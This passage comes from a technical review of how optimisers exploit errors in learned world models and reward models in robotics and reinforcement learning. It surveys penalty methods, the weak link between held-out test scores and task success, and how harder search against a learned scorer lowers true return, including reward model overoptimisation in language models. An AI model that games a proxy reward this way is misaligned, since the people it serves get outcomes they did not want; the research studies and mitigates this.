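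WoVR+ extends both the use of short rollouts and the control of the optimiser. It divides a long task into stages, each with its own recorded starting states, reward and time limit, so no stage has to start from the end of a long imagined rollout. On a four-stage phone-packaging task, success rose from 30% to 75%. Zhou and colleagues also changed how the policy explores. The policy outputs a short sequence of joint positions, and separate random changes to each position make the arm jitter, which the world model predicts poorly. They instead shift the whole sequence together, so the policy still tries new movements, but smoother ones.

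### Penalties for doubtful predictions

Another approach lets the optimiser search freely but lowers its reward where the world model may be wrong. Two methods from 2020 did this for systems that learn only from fixed recordings. Both train an ensemble, a group of world models that start from different random settings.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward r with

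r − λu

where u is the largest uncertainty that any model in the ensemble assigns to its own prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm from the model's error, a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its real return. The optimiser may then miss good policies, but it can't overrate bad ones. Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, compare the models' predictions with one another. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the imagined rollout ends with a large negative reward.

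Suppose five models predict returns of 10, 7, 2, −3 and −6 for hooking the drawer's top edge. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 6, so subtracting one standard deviation gives −4, and a planner will prefer almost any ordinary pull. But if all five models predict 10, there is no penalty. This could easily happen, because the models usually share a design and are trained on the same recordings. For example, every model trained on the mismatched Wall recordings that Tian and colleagues studied would probably learn the same mistake.

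Disagreement is still a useful warning. Spieler and Behnke studied a simulated running dog, measuring disagreement among five value estimates instead of five world models. Episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. Disagreement was less strongly correlated with the actual error in the values, at between 0.46 and 0.68, so a penalty based on it will miss some errors and penalise some accurate predictions.

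It can also block useful behaviour. When Spieler and Behnke added their penalty to TD-MPC2's usual planner, the score on a task in which a simulated humanoid reaches for a point fell from 5,037 to 399. Their own planner scored 2,751 with the same world model and penalty. One possible reason for the drop is that the penalty equals the average value estimate times the spread of the estimates times 0.01. For an average of 100 and a spread of 5, it removes 5% of the value. If both numbers are ten times larger, it removes 50%.

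Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, replace the ensemble with a detector. They have a world model predict short video clips from recorded actions and compare each clip with what really happened, using measures of motion, depth, image content and image quality. The detector learns to predict the resulting score without seeing the real outcome. It gives each imagined clip a score H, where a higher score means a less reliable clip, and the training reward becomes

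(1 − αH) × R

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty.

On 50 human-labelled clips, the detector scored 0.94, where chance is 0.5. Image quality alone scored 0.31, so sharper pictures were, if anything, a sign of less reliable predictions. Chen and colleagues then trained policies with and without the penalty, using a version of WoVR with no retraining. With α = 0.3, the penalty raised success by 8.0 points on the Spatial suite and 2.6 on Object, but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal. With α = 1, the penalty raised success on Goal by 2.2 points.

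A weakness in the formula may help explain why the best α varies. With α = 0.3, even a completely unreliable success keeps at least 70% of its reward, while a failure gets nothing. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of attempts. If a group contains one false success and the rest are failures, the rescaling cancels the penalty, and the policy learns from the false success as strongly as it would without the penalty. The penalty helps only when the group also contains a more reliable success.

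Chen and colleagues also tested HaWMPO on a real robot, where it succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for their version of WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that HaWMPO works better. The detector is also learned and makes its own errors. It learned from predictions for recorded actions, but policy training rewards any actions that produce a success the detector fails to flag.

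### Staying close to recorded behaviour

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without corrections from the real game. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The policy began by imitating the players and then improved entirely inside the world model.

Several features of the training limit what the policy can exploit. Imagined rollouts start from recorded situations, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitating policy. The policy learns only from whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not from the size of the difference. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to balance many tasks, but it should also keep a hugely overrated outcome from having more influence than a slightly overrated one.

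The choice of data matters too. Half of the training clips show players achieving one of the tasks, and the policy imitates those. A world model trained on the same clips could learn that attempts usually succeed. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the world model's predictions only on clips drawn evenly from all the recordings.

In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to find a diamond without practising in the game. The policy trained in the world model did better than the imitating policy, with larger gains on harder goals, so it must have learned a good deal that was true of the real game. But the main experiments don't compare predicted with actual returns, so the policy could have improved while also exploiting some of the world model's errors. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds,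 and items in the simulated inventory sometimes change for no reason, which could matter to a policy rewarded for obtaining items.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey first published in 2024 and since updated, attributes the success of training purely in imagination to a powerful model and large, varied data. This may be right, because the main experiments vary the type of agent and the design of the model but don't remove the precautions one at a time. As with WoVR, it isn't clear how much of the success comes from a better world model and how much from the way the policy uses it.

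### Precautions that depend on the whole system

When WoVR retrained its world model, any test score for the old model stopped applying. The policy then trained further in the new model and moved away from the data used to correct that model. However many times a team repeats this, the final policy will have changed since the last round of data was collected. The team can stop training and test that policy as it is, but not if the system keeps learning in use.

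Engineers also have to tune each precaution on the combined system. Zhou and colleagues set the keyframe for each task according to where the starting policy tended to fail. The best α in HaWMPO differed between suites, and PROWL needed a strong enough restraint on its adversary. None of these settings follows from the world model's score on a held-out test. Results can also depend heavily on the set-up. On the Object suite, Chen and colleagues' version of WoVR without retraining reached 49.6%, while Zhou and colleagues reported 76% to 77% without retraining, from nearly the same starting success rate.

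Because the precautions have to be tuned on the combined system, people who rely on them have given up on approving the world model and the optimiser separately. This isn't a flaw in the precautions, since engineers tune most machines as a whole.

The experiments also measure task success rather than safety. A policy that opens the drawer more often might still occasionally pull the front off, and a success rate doesn't distinguish that from a harmless miss. Even if none of WoVR's 30 attempts at the drawer had caused damage, the true rate of damage could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). Zhou and colleagues say they have no mathematical limit on how far a policy trained in their world model may fall short of the best real policy.

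## Whether a world model's test scores predict task success

An engineer who wants to know which of two world models is better before training a policy in either usually compares their scores on a held-out test. Several groups have measured how well such scores predict success at the task, and the results are mostly discouraging.

Engineers train a world model to predict recorded outcomes, but they use it to maximise reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference in goals "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Because of it, better predictions may not lead to more reward.

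To measure it, they trained 1,000 world models of cartpole, the pole-balancing task, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The same kind of planner used each model to choose actions. They then correlated the reward the planner earned with the model's log-likelihood, a test score that is higher when the model assigns higher probability to the recorded outcomes. A correlation of 1 would mean the score predicts reward perfectly, and 0 would mean it doesn't predict reward at all.

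| Data used for the test score | Correlation with reward, cartpole | Correlation with reward, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs from the learning process | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of situations | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On cartpole, the test with the broadest coverage was useless for predicting task success, probably because it included many situations that a competent planner never reaches. But expert runs were the best test data for cartpole and the worst for half-cheetah, so the results don't give a simple rule for choosing test data.

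Lambert and colleagues also searched for changes to a cartpole model that would lower the reward without lowering the model's test score. They altered only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the score rose slightly, so a good score doesn't guarantee good control. Because they searched for such a model deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

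Results like these may mean that no test of a world model by itself can predict success, because success also depends on the optimiser. Or these may have been poor tests, and better ones would predict well. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical risk consistent with either explanation. Carmakers typically develop the part of a self-driving car that forecasts movements separately from the part that controls the car, and parts that pass their individual tests may still fail when tested together.

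### Large differences and small ones

How well a test score predicts task success depends partly on how much the models being compared differ. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) took a published world model that predicts lists of numbers instead of images. They trained it for five more passes through its data for PushT, a task of pushing a block into place, and tested it after each pass. They ran this three times, each with a different random seed.

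The first pass cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four passes cut the error by another 11%, but success stayed between 93.6% and 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved from the first pass onwards, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In TwoRoom, a task of steering through a doorway, a 93% cut in error made no measurable difference to success.

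Some of this is noise. Cheung and He acknowledge that each test's 50 attempts are too few to detect a difference of less than about 4 to 7 points. If the later models differ by one point, most of that difference is luck, which no test score can predict. Cheung and He also found that an unchanged model's success rate could vary by up to 26 points between evaluation runs with different seeds.

A ceiling on success doesn't seem to explain the result. In the starting positions with the least training data, the model succeeded 80% of the time originally, 89% after the first pass and 88% after the fifth. So the test score was useful for detecting a large improvement but not small ones. Engineers often use it to detect small ones, for example when deciding which saved version of a model to keep.

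Success at a task can also be poor evidence about the world model. In one check in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), a robot planned with an untrained predictor instead of the trained one. In one comparison, success at opening a drawer fell from 30 out of 30 attempts to none. Closing a door worked just as well with the untrained predictor when the camera image was clear, because moving towards the goal image was enough. Tests of the world model can't predict success on a task like that, because the robot doesn't need a world model to do it.

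### Scores for video quality

Many recent world models are video generators, and their developers often score them on video quality. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that this repeats the mismatch Lambert and colleagues described.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on videos of two-armed robot tasks from the RoboTwin simulator. It averaged 16 measures of each model's videos, such as sharpness, smoothness and the accuracy of the arm's path, into a combined score. This score correlated 0.825 with human judgement of the videos, 0.600 with the videos' usefulness as training data for a policy, and 0.360 with success in planning.

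The last two figures are much less certain than the first. The training-data and planning comparisons covered only six of the 14 models, on two tasks with 100 attempts each. If the planning correlation uses one average per model, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91, so the true correlation could be as high as the one for human judgement. There was also little variation in success rates to predict. On the second task, ringing a bell, five of the six models succeeded 19% to 21% of the time.

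The planning test didn't involve a search either. The world model generated a video of the task from an instruction and a starting image, and another network inferred the arm movements that would produce that video. *WorldArena* is therefore evidence that good-looking video isn't enough to control a robot, but it can't show whether an optimiser would exploit the model's errors.

The combined score is also easy to criticise as a poor test. One of its 16 measures, "action following", is higher when a model's videos differ more from one instruction to the next, whether or not they are correct. Ctrl-World reproduced the arm's path more accurately than any of the other 13 models, yet it came eleventh for action following. Path accuracy, which seems more relevant, correlates only 0.16 with planning in the published results for the six models, compared with 0.71 for usefulness as training data.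 Six models are too few to show whether either correlation would persist in a larger sample.

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put world models inside a search in which an agent proposed several plans and used the world model's videos to choose between them. In most of the tests, the agent was a vision-language model, a program that takes both images and text. The researchers tested video generators both as released and after further training on recordings of actions and their results.

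The recognition task was to identify a partly hidden object while moving around a building. The navigation task was to find the place shown in a photograph, and the manipulation tasks involved a robot arm. This table gives success rates before and after the training on action data:

| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD | 57.7% → 61.0% | 40.3% → 43.1% | 44.0% → 46.5% |
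| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4% → 60.3% | 36.8% → 41.7% | 44.0% → 45.0% |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% → 62.6% | 38.2% → 45.1% | 44.0% (before only) |

Training on action data helped with recognition and navigation. In manipulation, the success rate was two percentage points higher with the best world model than with none, a difference of four attempts out of 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact and the robot's own movements are harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

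In *World-in-World*, visual quality did not track success on the recognition task, but a measure called controllability did. The visual quality score comes from two programs that predict how much people will like an image, so it doesn't compare predictions with what really happened. Controllability is 1 minus the perceptual difference between the predicted and true images after an action, which makes it much like an ordinary held-out test on action data. The result is therefore evidence against judging world models by how good their images look and, if anything, in favour of judging them by prediction error.

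It's only modest evidence for prediction error, though, because the extra training changed several things at once. The retrained models also took exact movement commands, whereas most of the originals took text, and they had been trained on footage of similar buildings. Any of these changes could have raised task success.

The same experiments show that task success also depends heavily on the rest of the system. Success at recognition rose from 53.36% to 60.98% when the agent used the retrained SVD for an average of 11 simulations per episode instead of 3. The world model was the same in both cases, and the gain of 7.6 points is more than twice what training on action data had added.

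The gain from retraining SVD also depended on the agent's own ability, so nobody could have predicted the gains for both agents from a test of SVD alone. The retrained SVD raised success at manipulation from 44.5% to 46.5% with the vision-language model, and from 24.0% to 44.7% with a weaker policy.

### When a less accurate model works better

If prediction error is the wrong target, one option is to train the world model for the result that engineers actually want. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, did this for robot policies. Let π⁺(T′) be the policy that results from one training update on rollouts from the world model T′. DRILL adjusts T′ to maximise

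J_T(π⁺(T′))

which is the updated policy's return in the target environment, here a simulator. To find the right adjustment, the full version of DRILL estimates how a small change in the world model would alter the policy update, and how that would alter the return. This takes 30 simulator runs per adjustment. A cheaper version needs no extra runs. It weights each pixel error by how often the policy visits the situation and by whether the action turned out better or worse than average.

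Kang and colleagues compared DRILL with two methods that train the world model to predict well. WMPO, also WoVR's baseline, trains the model to predict the next frame, and RLVR-World adds a reward for correct predictions.

| Training of the world model | Pixel error (thousandths) | Average success in five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| WMPO | 8.4 | 59.4% |
| RLVR-World | 7.2 | 64.7% |
| DRILL, cheaper version | 9.3 | 69.6% |
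| DRILL, full version | 9.8 | 72.5% |
| DRILL, starting from RLVR-World's model | 8.6 | 75.5% |

The full version beat WMPO by 13.1 points even though its pixel error was 17% higher. The extra simulator runs alone can't explain this, because a policy trained in the simulators with the same budget and no world model reached only 25.5%.

Choosing between WMPO and DRILL by pixel error would mean choosing the one with the lower success rate. But accuracy still seems to help when the training goals are similar. RLVR-World had a lower pixel error than WMPO and a higher success rate. Starting DRILL from RLVR-World's model also lowered the pixel error and raised success by another three points.

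Kang and colleagues propose a different diagnostic, which compares the change to the world model that would most reduce pixel error with the change that would most improve the policy's return. The more these two changes conflict, the worse the policy tends to do. The rank correlation between conflict and success is −0.89, far stronger than the correlation between pixel error and success. However, computing the conflict requires the policy, its training algorithm and the simulator, so the diagnostic tests the combined system.

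The errors that matter also seem to change as the policy learns. In one experiment, the researchers set the weights in the simpler version of DRILL using an early policy and never updated them. Average success in three simulators was 4.3 points lower than with updated weights, so even well-chosen weights can go out of date. These results all come from simulators, and the full version of DRILL trained its world model on returns from the same simulators that later scored the policies, so its advantage on a physical robot could be smaller.

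*PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) shows that some optimisers can do badly even with a perfect model. In its example, the aim is to throw a ball as far as possible with a wall in the way. The ball sticks to the wall if it hits it, so the distance jumps at the angle where the ball just clears the top. A search that follows gradients can get stuck at angles where the ball hits the wall.

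| What the search used | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| The true function | 0 | 16.85 |
| An ordinary learned model | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| A smoother learned model | 1.13 | 3.47 |

Any test of accuracy would rank these three in exactly the wrong order. Testing for value equivalence wouldn't help, because a model that gives every throw its true value has the same jump. The right order also depends on the optimiser. A search that tried a thousand angles would do best with the true function.

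This failure isn't model exploitation, because the search with the true function had no errors to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Of three world models, the smoothest had the highest prediction error and led to the best policy. Three models is a small sample, and accuracy did matter on five other tasks, where their method needed world models trained for longer to earn high rewards.

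### Testing the actions that the optimiser will try

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEcho, a test designed to include actions that expert recordings leave out. It contains 1,750 action sequences for 50 RoboTwin tasks and the simulator's true outcome for each sequence. Some sequences repeat an expert's demonstration. Others apply the expert's movements from a different starting state or change them slightly, and the rest come from a trained policy or from random sampling of feasible movements.

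The world model generates a video for each sequence, and another program estimates the path of the robot's hands in it. The score is roughly the distance between this path and the true one, with a fixed penalty if the picture breaks down. Six world models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse on the other movements, by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres, which a test using only demonstrations would not have shown. Training on a wider range of movements reduced the overall error of all six.

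The actions used to test a world model may matter more than the measure used to score it. In the published results for 14 trained models, a standard pixel-level measure of fidelity has a correlation of −0.93 with the error in the path (without the penalty). The pixel-level measure therefore ranks the models in nearly the same order as the path error does, provided that it covers a wide range of actions and uses the true outcome of each.

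It's less clear how well WorldEcho predicts the success of policies. Chen and colleagues compared policies trained in only two of the world models. Their own model, WorldSync, had an error of about 2.3 centimetres, and Ctrl-World, which was trained on demonstrations, had an error of 3.8 centimetres. On four real-robot tasks, the policies from WorldSync succeeded in 78 of 100 attempts and those from Ctrl-World in 61. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. But two models give only one comparison, and WorldSync also had more varied training data and a different design. The result fits the idea that better tests predict more, but it doesn't show how much more.

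*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared many more models in a much simpler world. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them, such as the position of a distracting object, have no effect on the task. The researchers tested 55 world models with the same type of planner. They made 48 of the models by adding noise to the true dynamics, which let them choose where the errors fell.

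Total prediction error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with task success, while error on the six relevant numbers had a rank correlation of −0.84. In the most extreme comparison, two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% of the time with the other.

This is the clearest evidence that a test of the world model alone, without running the planner, can predict success. But Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the world. When they estimated relevance from a learned model, as an engineer with a real robot would have to, the result was negative. Relevance also changed with the task. In a second version, a colour that had been irrelevant determined which of two goals was safe, and the ranking of the models reversed.

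*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) predicts task success from an offline measure called the plannable range. If the range is positive, a planner should succeed at least 95% of the time, and if it is zero, at most 30%. This rule was right for seven of eight additional tasks. Separating tasks a planner can do from tasks it can't is easier than ranking similar models on one task, but it is still useful before running a robot.

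### Poor tests, or the limits of testing one part

The case for better tests is strong but limited. Many of the most discouraging results come from tests that scored how predictions looked, or that averaged scores over recorded actions regardless of which actions the planner would choose. Tests predicted task success better when they compared predictions with true outcomes for a wide range of actions, or counted only the errors that affect a decision.

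The tests that better predict task success all use something from the rest of the system. WorldEcho includes movements from a trained policy. The grid-world measure requires knowing which parts of the state the task depends on, and the diagnostic from *DRILL* requires the policy and the simulator. As a test gets better at predicting success, it becomes more specific to one task or optimiser.

The sceptics are right that no score for a world model alone can predict the success rate, since SVD helped one agent far more than another. Ranking several world models for one fixed optimiser is more realistic, and the grid-world results show that it is possible in at least one simple case. The optimiser has to stay fixed because a different kind of search could reverse the ranking, as the ball and the wall show.

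An experiment to settle how well test scores predict task success would score a dozen or more world models on a test like WorldEcho, then train policies in each of them with several optimisers. None of these studies did all of this.

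## Whether stronger search turns small errors into failures

In the earlier example with rare faulty plans, more search helped at first and then did harm, even though the world model stayed the same. To test whether real systems behave this way, researchers keep the learned part fixed, vary how hard the optimiser searches, and measure the true outcome.

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models. One of their methods was best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest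 score.

As optimisation increased, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from what the language model originally produced. For best-of-n, d is about 2.1 when n is 256 and 3.2 when n is 60,000. The gain in true score followed

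R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the errors catch up with it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true score that optimisation could reach.

Ordinary errors alone wouldn't make the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the answers are unlike any in the reward model's training data.

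### A planner with a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, ran a similar experiment on simulated robots. In most of the experiment, only the reward was learned. The planner used the simulator's true dynamics, so it predicted the outcome of each movement correctly but could score that outcome wrongly.

The planner builds on a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it takes the policy's next 20 actions as a plan, makes 256 randomly altered copies and simulates them all. A learned scorer predicts each plan's return Ĵᵢ, and the planner weights the plan in proportion to exp(Ĵᵢ/λ). It then averages the plans using these weights and carries out the first action of the average. Lowering λ shifts the weights from almost equal to nearly all on the top-scoring plan. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search.

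The scorer is a small neural network that learns from pairs of recorded clips, each labelled to show which clip is better. Crowd workers supplied 2,000 labels for two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. For robot-arm tasks, most labels came from a program that usually preferred the clip with the higher true return. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some pairs themselves, without knowing the true returns. The scorers were right 75% to 97% of the time on pairs kept out of training.

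This table gives average true returns, with successes in brackets for the arm tasks:

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no search | True reward, hard search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 program labels | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) |
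| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) |
| Plate-slide, 500 program labels | 1,111 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) |

With a learned reward, hard search did worse than gentle search in every row, and worse than no search. The largest drop was on the drawer task with human labels, where the return was 76% below the cloned policy's and the drawer never opened.

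With the true reward, moving from gentle to hard search raised the return on HalfCheetah from 884 to 980, so hard search isn't harmful in itself. On Hopper it lowered the return from 575 to 396, because the robot usually fell over before the end of the episode and a 20-step plan is too short to reveal the fall in advance. Some of Hopper's losses therefore don't come from the learned reward.

More labels made hard search safe on the drawer task but not on plate-slide. With 2,000 labels, hard search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but cut the return on plate-slide from 977 to 319. In a third arm task, opening a window, hard search helped however many labels the scorer had.

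### Why accurate scorers failed

The scorer with human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but was the worst to plan with. Bakshi and Bose traced this to 55 of the 300 pairs, which the labeller had marked as too close to call. When they retrained the scorer with all 300 pairs labelled by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept the true-return labels but left out those 55 pairs, it never did. It still opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they left out 55 random pairs instead.

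The planner's 256 plans are variations on a single plan, so it mostly chooses between similar options. A scorer trained only on clear-cut comparisons has had little training on such close choices. In one recorded run with the human-label scorer, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

Bakshi and Bose also measured the correlation between predicted and true returns across the planner's own 256 plans. For the drawer scorer with 500 labels, this correlation was only 0.07, although held-out accuracy was 88%. The Hopper scorer's single-step scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true rewards on the recorded data, but its correlation on the planner's plans was 0.66. A held-out test could therefore overstate or understate how well a scorer works on the planner's plans.

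### How wrong the chosen plan can be

Bakshi and Bose also derived a limit on the damage that a given amount of search can do. Let J be a plan's true return and e = Ĵ − J the scorer's error. Let wᵢ be the weight of plan i relative to an equal share, so that the weights average 1. The true gain from searching is the weighted average of J minus its plain average, which equals the average of (wᵢ − 1)Jᵢ. The predicted gain is the same expression with Ĵ in place of J. Subtracting one from the other gives

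predicted gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē)

where ē is the average error. Subtracting ē changes nothing, because the terms wᵢ − 1 average zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ·s

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors over the planner's own proposals, and s is the root mean square of wᵢ − 1, which measures how strongly the planner favours some plans over others. If it shares the weight equally among the best k of N plans, each of those has a relative weight of N/k and the rest have zero, which gives

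s = √(N/k − 1)

With k = N there is no search and s is 0. For the single best of 256 plans, s is √255, or about 16.

The earlier example with 256 plans and ordinary errors, where σ = 1, shows what this means in practice.

| Plans sharing the weight | s | Predicted gain | Guaranteed gain (predicted gain − σs) | Average true gain if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
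| Best 128 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.8 | −1.1 | 1.4 |
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 4.0 | −12.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors are independent, choosing the plan with the highest predicted score is the right policy. But an engineer who knows only the spread of the errors can't rule out that nearly all of the error falls on the chosen plan, much as it does with the rare faulty plan. In this example, searching harder therefore raises the expected gain but removes the worst-case guarantee.

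### A rule for when to stop searching

The bound leads to a stopping rule. Bakshi and Bose proved that the largest guaranteed gain comes from weights that grow in proportion to how far a plan's score exceeds a cut-off, with zero weight below it. A setting λ again controls how concentrated the weights are. Searching a little harder adds λs of predicted gain for each unit of s, and σ of possible error. The planner should therefore search harder until

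λs = σ

and then stop. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no amount of search guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all the plans equally.

When Bakshi and Bose gave the rule the true σ and tested it on single decisions at 2,042 states, it never lost true return. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in ten of the thirteen settings, but in its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return. A robot makes a decision at every step of an episode, so it has many chances to meet such a state.

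In practice nobody knows σ. Disagreement among five scorers underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because the scorers shared mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and count the share c that the scorer puts in the same order. Assuming roughly normal returns, they convert this to a correlation

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

and set σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. If the scorer orders 75% of the pairs correctly, σ is about 0.71 times the spread. If it orders half of them correctly or fewer, the planner doesn't search.

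When the true returns supplied the 100 rankings, the rule succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the three arm settings in the table. Its average return was 840 on the drawer with program labels and 959 on plate-slide, compared with 611 and 351 for hard search with the same group of scorers. The cloned policy scored 898 and 1,111 without searching, so the rule prevented most of the damage on these tasks, but searching still wasn't worth it. With human labels, the rule correctly chose not to search. It did slightly better than the cloned policy on Hopper (539 against 502) and slightly worse on HalfCheetah (357 against 412), where less cautious settings outperformed both.

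A real robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the 100 pairs, and someone who shares the scorer's mistakes could confirm them. When the rankings came from the author who had labelled the scorer's training data, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the rule searched very little, and the drawer opened every time. Correcting for the many pairs that people call ties restored the first author's result to 10 out of 10.

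Better labels improved the return more than cautious search did. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels for clips of the planner's own behaviour, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the scorers, the return reached 975, higher than the cloned policy's.

### When the learned part is the dynamics

These results all concern learned rewards, and a world model's predictions of movement might respond to search differently. Bakshi and Bose tested this by replacing the true dynamics with five networks trained on recorded movements. With the true reward, hard search still reached a return of 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer task, well above the cloned policy. With the learned reward, harder search again lowered the return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task. In these two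 tasks, errors in the learned dynamics only reduced the benefit of search, whereas errors in the learned reward cancelled it.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, varied the search more directly. They took two published world models, which score a plan by how close its predicted end state is to a goal image, and changed none of their parameters. The small search tried 5 rounds of 64 plans and the large one 30 rounds of 300, about 28 times as many. These are the success rates for one of the models, JEPA-WM, over 144 episodes per task:

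| Task | One plan, small search | One plan, large search | Replanning, small search | Replanning, large search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (steering a ball) | 61.8% | 77.1% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 12.5% | 67.4% | 36.1% | 68.1% |
| Wall (passing through a door) | 27.1% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 87.5% |

Success rose in all six comparisons, and also in all six with the other model, DINO-WM. This is strong evidence against the idea that more search must make an imperfect world model fail. Success could still fall with a larger search, since Zhang and Li tried only two search sizes.

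Zhang and Li also found signs of the problem that Bakshi and Bose describe. They ran the candidate plans in the simulator and measured how much worse the top-scoring plan was than the best one available, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means picking at random. On PointMaze with the small search, the model scored 0.39 on plans from the first round and 0.61 on plans from the last, so it was worst at ranking the plans that the search had already favoured.

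After the large search, the top-scoring PointMaze plan succeeded 75.7% of the time, and a random plan from the same final round succeeded 76.9% of the time. The extra search helped by moving the whole group of candidates towards the goal, but choosing the top-scoring one did not improve the success rate.

When Zhang and Li scored the true end states instead of the predicted ones, the PointMaze figure fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of the error there came from the predicted movements. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Most of the error there would have remained even if the movements had been predicted perfectly, because distance to the goal image was a poor measure of success.

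The most closely controlled test found that extra search did a little harm. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) also used Push-T, with a planner that improves one plan by repeated small changes. The test replayed the first ten commands of each attempt exactly, then varied the number of rounds of changes for a single planning decision. The robot succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 rounds, 8 with 8 rounds and 7 with 12 rounds. In one of the two cases that changed from success to failure, the predicted distance to the goal fell from 19.7 to 10.3 even as the real attempt failed. But both cases came from the same starting scene, so the test shows that extra search can do harm, but not how often.

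Stronger search can also improve results, sometimes only up to a point. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a learned planner improved with up to eight refinement steps, and further steps made no noticeable difference. The recognition agent in *World-in-World* also did better with more simulations from the same world model.

### The same choices judged twice

Tasks differ in many ways besides the accuracy of the model, so comparing them makes the effect of accuracy hard to isolate. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, avoided this problem in a study of engineering design. A simpler simulator scored candidate designs, and more detailed simulators served as references. The simpler simulator was a set of fitted equations, not a learned world model, but the optimiser used it in the same way.

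Flynn used lists of designs short enough to score completely, so he knew exactly how good the low-compute simulator's top-ranked design was. He measured regret on a scale from 0 for the reference's best design to 1 for its worst. Language models then proposed designs, and for the key comparison he scored the same proposals, chosen in the same way, against two references.

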